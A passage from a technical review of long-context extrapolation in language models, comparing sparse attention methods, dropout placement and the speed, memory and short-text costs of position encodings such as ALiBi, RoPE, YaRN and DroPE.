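| Full attention, HoPE | 75 / 4 / 5 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| With log-length scaling | 100 / 97 / 18 | 100 / 83 / 21 | 98 / 48 / 6 |

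Dilution was therefore a main cause of the failure, and sparse attention isn't necessary for finding a single needle at 16 times the training length. This combination did much better than the RoPE model with YaRN, which found 44% of single needles at 131,072 tokens, but variable tracking hardly recovered.

### Why NSA fails with stable entropy

NSA's attention stays almost as concentrated as that of HiLS, but entropy doesn't show whether the attention goes to the right place. The third diagnostic therefore checks how highly the selector ranks the block that contains the needed fact. A block counts as ranked first if it comes first in at least one layer and group of heads. For single needles, the percentages were:

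| | First, 8,192 | First, 65,536 | Top eight, 8,192 | Top eight, 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiLS, HoPE | 97 | 98 | 97 | 98 |
| HiLS, NoPE | 97 | 74 | 97 | 96 |
| NSA, HoPE | 29 | 10 | 84 | 34 |
| DashAttention, HoPE | 38 | 1 | 90 | 14 |

NSA ranks blocks poorly even within the training length of 8,192 tokens, where it chooses among only about 128 blocks of 64 tokens. This fits the argument of Hu, Wei and colleagues that averaged summaries hide the small details a model has to retrieve. At 65,536 tokens there are about 1,000 blocks, and NSA often ranks the needed one too low to select it. It then attends to a fixed number of the wrong blocks.

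HiLS with NoPE fails differently. In the task with two needles among several, 96% of the needed blocks were still in the top eight at 65,536 tokens, but only 28% ranked first. HiLS uses its scores to weight the blocks as well as to select them, so a needed block that ranks fifth may contribute too little to the answer.

Good ranking isn't enough either. On variable tracking, the model with the T5 bias had more trouble combining facts than finding them. The share of evidence that ranked first rose from 35% at 8,192 tokens to 57% at 65,536, while its accuracy fell.

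### Practice at the tasks

These models show that retrieval can extend to 64 times the training length without any long training text. They don't show that the same is true of everything a model does with long text, because the three tasks were synthetic and 5% of the training samples were examples of them. The scoring also supplied the correct preceding tokens, but this is a smaller limitation because an answer counted only if every token was right.

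An experiment in the original HiLS paper suggests how much the practice mattered. Hu, Wei and colleagues trained their 345-million-parameter models on another 10 billion tokens from Ai2's long-document mixture, in sequences of 256,000 tokens. With its rotation speeds unchanged, HiLS's scores on the three tasks at 512,000 tokens fell from 99, 91 and 66 to 97, 64 and 19. Variable tracking also fell at 8,000 tokens, from 72 to 42, so text length alone can't explain the decline. The most likely explanation is that the model was no longer practising the exercises, as the paper doesn't mention them for this stage.

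Extrapolation is also harder on ordinary text than on needle retrieval. The original HiLS model's perplexity improved from 4.94 at 8,000 tokens to 4.34 at 32,000, then rose to 5.95 at 512,000. Harder text probably doesn't explain the rise, because a sliding-window model's perplexity fell slightly between 8,000 and 512,000 tokens.

### Larger tests of sparse attention

Hu, Wei and colleagues also trained a HiLS model with 1.4 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens in 8,000-token sequences. At 512,000 tokens it scored 92, 99 and 60 on the three tasks, while a full-attention model with RoPE was close to zero by 32,000. The single-needle score varied between 64 and 92 during training, and the final checkpoint happened to be the best. Perplexity rose from 4.02 at 8,000 tokens to 8.58 at 512,000.

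The 7-billion-parameter test started from an early Olmo 3 checkpoint, in which one layer in four attends to the whole text. HiLS replaced those layers, and the model was then trained on 50 billion tokens in 8,000-token sequences. Again, 5% of the samples were exercises in the three test tasks. Average accuracy was 99% at 8,000 tokens and 95% at 128,000. With the original full-attention layers and the same training, it fell from nearly 100% to zero. Tencent released the converted model as *HiLS-Attention-7B*, a base model without instruction tuning.

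On LongBench, which has more realistic tasks, the converted model scored 33.2, compared with 31.7 for the full-attention version with YaRN. But HiLS with NoPE also scored 33.2, even though it had failed completely on the synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens. LongBench's inputs are evidently too short to show HoPE's advantage over NoPE.

*Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method, RecSA, more broadly. RecSA builds a tree by summarising every 16 tokens, then every 16 summaries, and so on. Each query starts at the top, selects up to 256 summaries at each level and expands them into the candidates for the level below. RecSA renumbers the candidates at every level before applying RoPE, so no distance exceeds 4,095.

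They applied it to Qwen3-4B and trained on 0.62 billion tokens in 32,000-token sequences, including synthetic retrieval tasks. The baselines had the same backbone training. DSA is DeepSeek's sparse attention, which scores every earlier token. Averages over all 13 RULER tasks, in per cent, were:

| | 32,000 | 131,000 | 524,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecSA | 94.7 | 83.3 | 69.7 | 60.5 | 49.3 |
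| DSA, Dual Chunk Attention | 95.2 | 77.5 | 55.2 | 36.8 | 22.6 |
| Full attention, Dual Chunk Attention | 94.6 | 78.5 | 58.0 | 40.0 | 27.6 |
| Full attention, YaRN | 94.5 | 80.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

RecSA and DSA with Dual Chunk Attention both keep distances within the trained range and attend to the same number of entries. RecSA's lead therefore more likely comes from how well it selects those entries, as in the comparison of HiLS with NSA.

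RecSA still loses more than a third of its score between 32,000 and a million tokens. At a million tokens, it scored 95% on variable tracking, but only 6% on the hardest needle task and 6% on questions that require combining two documents. These figures are rough because each task had only 16 examples at that length. On multiple-choice questions about whole novels, RecSA scored 66.8, compared with 34.5 for the original model with YaRN and 66.4 for InfiniteHiP, a sparse method that requires no training.

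Qwen3-4B had also been through Alibaba's long-text stage at 32,000 tokens, so it wasn't extending from short texts alone. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models* (Leng et al., 2026) reports a much larger jump, from training at 4,000 tokens to 32 million on RULER and BABILong. According to Wang and colleagues, those models had about 240 million parameters and were fine-tuned on RULER tasks.

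### Regularisation as a remedy

The decline of the NoPE model during training resembles the overfitting to length that Vasylenko and colleagues found when they trained 400-million-parameter models from scratch with L = 2,000. When they used weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, RULER scores at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens peaked early and then collapsed. Removing weight decay delayed the peak and made it 55% higher, but the score still fell by almost half by the end of training. The harm from weight decay is surprising because it normally helps a model generalise.

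Dropout delayed the decline much longer, but only in the right place. Developers usually apply it to a layer's output, before the next layer normalises the vector to a standard size. Dropout makes the vector larger on average, so normalisation then shrinks its mean by a factor of about

$$\left(1 + \frac{p}{1-p}\,\kappa\right)^{-1/2}$$

where p is the share of numbers set to zero and κ is the share of the vector's squared size that comes from the latest layer. With p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the mean is 9% smaller in training than in use. Applying dropout after normalisation removes this mismatch. SmolLM3's perfect needle scores depended on this change. With dropout in the usual place, the model found 82% of single needles at 8,000 tokens and only 6% at 16,000.

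The effect also appears in Mamba2, a recurrent model without attention or position encodings. Mamba2 found no needles at 16,000 tokens after ordinary further training at 2,000, but found all of them after training with dropout. Dropout doesn't replace log-length scaling, though. On many-example classification at 512,000 tokens, SmolLM3 scored 76.2 with both and 68.0 with VPAD alone.

Dropout also helped with tasks less artificial than needle searches. On HELMET's questions about long documents at 32,000 tokens, the score rose from 6.7 after ordinary further training to 18.6 with VPAD, and on questions with retrieved passages it rose from 0 to 31.0. Both VPAD scores are low, but the model had trained only on 4,000-token sequences.

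## What each approach costs in speed, memory and short-text quality

With good code, most position encodings slow a model by only a few per cent. The length of the training sequences affects speed much more. Extending DeepSeek-V3 to long texts took more than five times as much processor time per token as its main training, but this was practical because the extension covered less than 1% of the tokens. Methods that avoid training on long sequences save that processor time, but several make the model worse on short texts or require a target length in advance.

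| | Time and memory | Short texts | Target length needed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi | 2% to 4% more time with recent kernels | similar perplexity, weaker reading comprehension | no |
| T5 bias | 9% to 72% slower training, depending on code and length | close to RoPE | no |
| xPos with block mask | 6% more time than sinusoidal, less attention work on long inputs | same as RoPE or slightly better | no |
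| FIRE | faster than the T5 bias, and faster than RoPE if layers share the bias | close to RoPE | no |
| YaRN with a fixed factor | same as RoPE | somewhat worse | yes |
| DroPE | billions of tokens of extra short training for a finished model | almost full recovery | to tune one constant |
| Continued pretraining | several times the computation per token | depends on the mix of texts | yes |

### Training speed and memory

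When Press and colleagues introduced ALiBi, they timed four encodings in their 16-layer Wikipedia model on one V100 processor. The figures are thousands of words per second in training:

| Training length | Sinusoidal | ALiBi | RoPE | T5 bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 28.5 | 28.3 | 20.0 | 14.4 |
| 1,024 | 26.0 | 25.8 | 17.7 | 13.0 |
| 3,072 | 15.3 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 4.3 |

The T5 bias halved the speed at the two shorter lengths and cut it by 72% at the longest. But much of this slowdown depends on the code. Press and colleagues cite a benchmark on Google's TPU chips in which the T5 bias was only 8.7% slower than the sinusoidal encoding. They learned after their experiments that an optimised version of RoPE would have been only 2% slower.

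ALiBi itself is no faster than the sinusoidal encoding, so any saving has to come from training on shorter sequences. In the 1.3-billion-parameter test, 50,000 updates took 5,900 GPU hours for ALiBi at 1,024 tokens and 6,700 for the sinusoidal model at 2,048. ALiBi also used 11% less memory and reached a given perplexity 11% sooner on average.

Halving the length saved so little because attention accounts for only a small part of the work at these lengths. For a model with N parameters, n layers and token vectors of d entries, a standard estimate of the operations per training token is

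$$C \approx 6N + 6\,n\,d\,L$$

Only the second term, for attention, grows with the sequence length L. In this model, which has 25 layers and vectors of 2,048 entries, shortening the sequence from 2,048 tokens to 1,024 removes about 4% of the operations. The rest of the measured saving probably came from less memory traffic, since attention code in 2021 usually wrote every score to memory. Newer code avoids this, so the same change would probably save less today.

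xPos takes 6% more time than absolute positions and almost the same time as RoPE, according to Sun and colleagues. Its block mask saves work on long inputs. In a text of 8,192 tokens, each token attends to about 740 others on average, compared with about 4,100 under ordinary causal attention.

FIRE runs its small network on every pair of tokens in every layer. Li and colleagues timed a 125-million-parameter model on inputs of 2,048 tokens and found FIRE faster than the T5 bias. A version that computes the bias once and shares it among all layers was faster than every other encoding they timed except NoPE, which has nothing to compute. Sharing the bias raised perplexity by about 7% at 512 tokens and 4% at 8,192.

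### Support in attention kernels

The code that runs attention on a processor is called a kernel. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel from 2022, works through the scores in small tiles and never writes the whole table to the processor's main memory. RoPE requires no changes to FlashAttention because the program rotates the queries and keys before the kernel starts.

When position is encoded as an additive bias, the attention kernel must add that bias to every score. If the program stores the biases in a table, the kernel must also read the table, which grows with the square of the sequence length. Press and colleagues stored one table per head. For 32 heads and 131,072 tokens, 16-bit tables would take about 1.1 terabytes.

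ALiBi can do without the table, because its penalty is itself a dot product of two short vectors, as Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *FlashBias*, point out:

$$-m(i-j) = (-m,\ -m\,i)\cdot(-j,\ 1)$$

Ordinary attention gives exactly the same result as ALiBi if two entries are appended to each query and key, with a factor to cancel the division by √d. Wu and colleagues timed this method and two others on a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 2,048 tokens. ALiBi added 4% to training time with FlashAttention's own bias support, 3% with FlexAttention (a PyTorch tool that compiles custom attention formulas), and about 2% with the two extra entries.

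Learned biases are harder to support because training must also calculate how the loss changes with each bias. When Wu and colleagues tested a physics model with a learned distance bias, FlashAttention used 12.8 GB at 8,192 points and ran out of memory at 16,384. A version that split the bias into short vectors needed 2 GB at 16,384. They did not test FIRE, and its network may be harder to split this way, but any program that stores FIRE's bias as a full table has the same memory problem.

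Kernel support may have helped RoPE prevail over ALiBi, though there is no direct evidence for it. FlashAttention gained built-in support for ALiBi only on 22 December 2023, according to a footnote in *HyPE* (2023), a paper on another distance bias. By then ALiBi was more than two years old, and Meta had released two generations of Llama models with RoPE. Still, MosaicML had trained MPT-7B with ALiBi earlier that year. Today a difference of 2% to 4% is too small to decide the choice between them, and Schröder and colleagues' explanation, that RoPE did better in later comparisons, seems at least as important.

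### The computation for a long final stage

When sequences grow from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, the number of attention scores grows 256-fold per sequence and 16-fold per token. Total computation grows less. For a model the size of Llama-2-7B, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, the formula above gives about three times as many operations per token at the longer length.

DeepSeek has disclosed what this meant for a real model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the main training covered 14.8 trillion tokens in sequences of about 4,000 and took 2.664 million GPU hours. The extension to 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens covered about 122 billion tokens and took 119,000 hours:

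| | Tokens | GPU hours | Hours per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | 14.8 trillion | 2,664,000 | 180 |
| Extension | 122 billion | 119,000 | 975 |
| All main training at the extension's rate | 14.8 trillion | about 14.4 million | 975 |

Training at these lengths throughout would have taken about five times as long as the two stages together. Training entirely at 128,000 tokens would probably have taken even longer, because half of the extension used sequences of only 32,000. The last row is only a rough estimate, since some of the extra time per token may reflect less efficient settings in a short stage.

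DeepSeek's context extension took about 4% of the combined GPU time, so a perfect zero-shot method would have saved at most that much. The saving would be larger for teams that train on a trillion or more tokens at greater context lengths, as K2-Horizon's developers did, although the model also learns other things from that text.

### Short-text quality by encoding

Perplexity on short texts differs little among the encodings. In Press and colleagues' largest test, ALiBi scored 9.16 at its training length of 1,024 tokens and the sinusoidal encoding scored 9.15. On 256-token book excerpts, Sun and colleagues measured 33.18 for xPos, 33.27 for RoPE and 34.25 for ALiBi.

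The differences are larger on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of short tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on a mixture of these tasks with inputs of up to 1,024 tokens, half the training length. The averages below, in per cent, are recalculated from 15 individual scores:

| | 125 million parameters | 350 million parameters |
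|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| FIRE | 71.1 | 74.5 |
| RoPE, interpolated | 70.7 | 74.7 |
| T5 bias | 70.6 | 73.6 |
| KERPLE | 70.2 | 74.7 |
| NoPE | 67.7 | 72.5 |
| ALiBi | 65.5 | 68.4 |

The top five are too close to rank with confidence, since one of the tasks has only 100 questions. ALiBi is clearly behind, especially on tasks with longer passages. When the smaller models had to fill in a name missing from a statement about a news article, ALiBi scored 29 and RoPE 47. When they had to judge whether two short questions meant the same thing, ALiBi scored 88 and RoPE 90. ALiBi gives more weight to recent text, which is a plausible cause. It is less likely that the ALiBi model is just weaker in general, because KERPLE had about the same perplexity at 512 tokens but scored 48 on the news articles.

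FIRE avoids a loss on short texts only because of its two adjustments. With the unadjusted fraction of the text as its input, the smaller model averaged 69.1. Adding the logarithm raised the average to 70.4, and then adding the threshold, which keeps exact distances in short texts, raised it to 71.1.

### Fixed YaRN scaling

Alibaba's Qwen developers warn that a fixed scale factor, which also changes the rotation angles in short texts, can make a model worse at handling them. In *Clarifications on how to use YaRN*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a member of the team writes that a factor of 4 extends the model to 128,000 tokens but that "shorter length accuracy may degrade". They suggest that a factor of 2 may be enough for 64,000 tokens.

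A Qwen model card carried a similar warning, which appears in an edit titled *remove part about long context modifications*. According to the card, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, supported only a constant factor at the time, regardless of input length.

Neither warning includes a figure for the loss, which is probably smaller than the 14% rise in perplexity that a factor of 16 caused in LLaMA 7B. Training on long text does not necessarily remove the problem. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a RoPE model with YaRN on long sequences, and its predictions on 512-token texts got worse.

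Users can avoid the loss by switching the scaling on only for inputs that need it. Fewer inputs need it now that native lengths have grown. Qwen lists its 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model at 262,144 tokens without extension and up to 1,010,000 with it, so most ordinary documents now fit without scaling.

### Recovery after further training

Both the changed angles and the choice of data can damage short-text skills during training on long text. If the long stage consists mostly of books and code repositories, the model gets little practice on short documents, and nothing in the training loss stops it from getting worse at them. Mixing in short text makes the loss penalize that decline. The Allen Institute for AI chose 34% long text over 66% for this reason, while Gao and colleagues used about 60%, so the safe proportion probably depends on which texts are used.

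DroPE stays at the original length, but removing RoPE disrupts the model, which then has to recover. Gelberg and colleagues followed the recovery on six multiple-choice tests of science knowledge and common sense:

| | Original | After DroPE |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 360 million parameters | 53.1 | 53.4 |
| SmolLM, 1.7 billion parameters | 60.3 | 60.6 |

The DroPE versions had also trained on billions of additional tokens, so their slight gains do not show that removing RoPE improves a model. A fair comparison would give the original model the same extra training with RoPE still in place. Scores rose on some tests and fell on others. The smaller model gained 1.7 points on easy science questions but lost 1.4 on WinoGrande, where the model has to work out what an ambiguous word refers to.

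Gelberg and colleagues report that the smaller model regained over 95% of its original performance within 5 billion tokens. This percentage overstates the recovery, because guessing would already score about 33 on these tests. A score of 50.4, which is 95% of the original, preserves only about 86% of the model's lead over guessing. Recovery therefore took longer than the percentage implies, though even the shortest complete run, of 30 billion tokens, almost matched the original on every test.

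The learning rate affects how quickly a model recovers. At a high rate, SmolLM's training became unstable and ended with a loss of 6.33. When Gelberg and colleagues normalised the queries and keys at that rate, the loss was 2.50. At about a third of that rate, the loss was 2.53 without normalisation, so DroPE does not depend on normalisation.

### Knowing the target length

With a fixed scale factor, users of position interpolation, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN have to choose the target length before the model reads anything, and a wrong guess hurts performance. In Li and colleagues' tests on books and film scripts, a RoPE model interpolated for 8,192 tokens collapsed at twice that length, while the same model interpolated for 32,768 did worse at 8,192 than the version interpolated for that length.

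Dynamic scaling adjusts the factor as the text grows, which conflicts with caching. While a model generates text, the program stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. For Llama-2-7B and a text of 131,072 tokens, this cache takes about 69 GB in 16-bit numbers. The stored keys normally include their rotations, which become wrong when the factor changes. A user describes this problem in the forum post *Issue with DynamicYaRN and Key-Value Cache Reuse in vLLM*.

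A program can store the keys unrotated and rotate them again at each step, which takes extra time. Even then, the result differs slightly from processing the whole text from scratch, because the keys in higher layers depend on what lower layers computed under the old factor.

ALiBi, the T5 bias, xPos and NoPE have no such factor. FIRE rescales distances, but only by the attending token's position, so it needs no target length and its stored keys remain valid.

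DroPE falls in between, because it has no angles to rescale but the multiplier on its attention scores has to be tuned for the target length. The best setting varied between models, so a developer can't copy it from one to another. At eight times the training length, the multiplier would be 1.86 for the model that Gelberg and colleagues trained from scratch and 1.21 for SmolLM.
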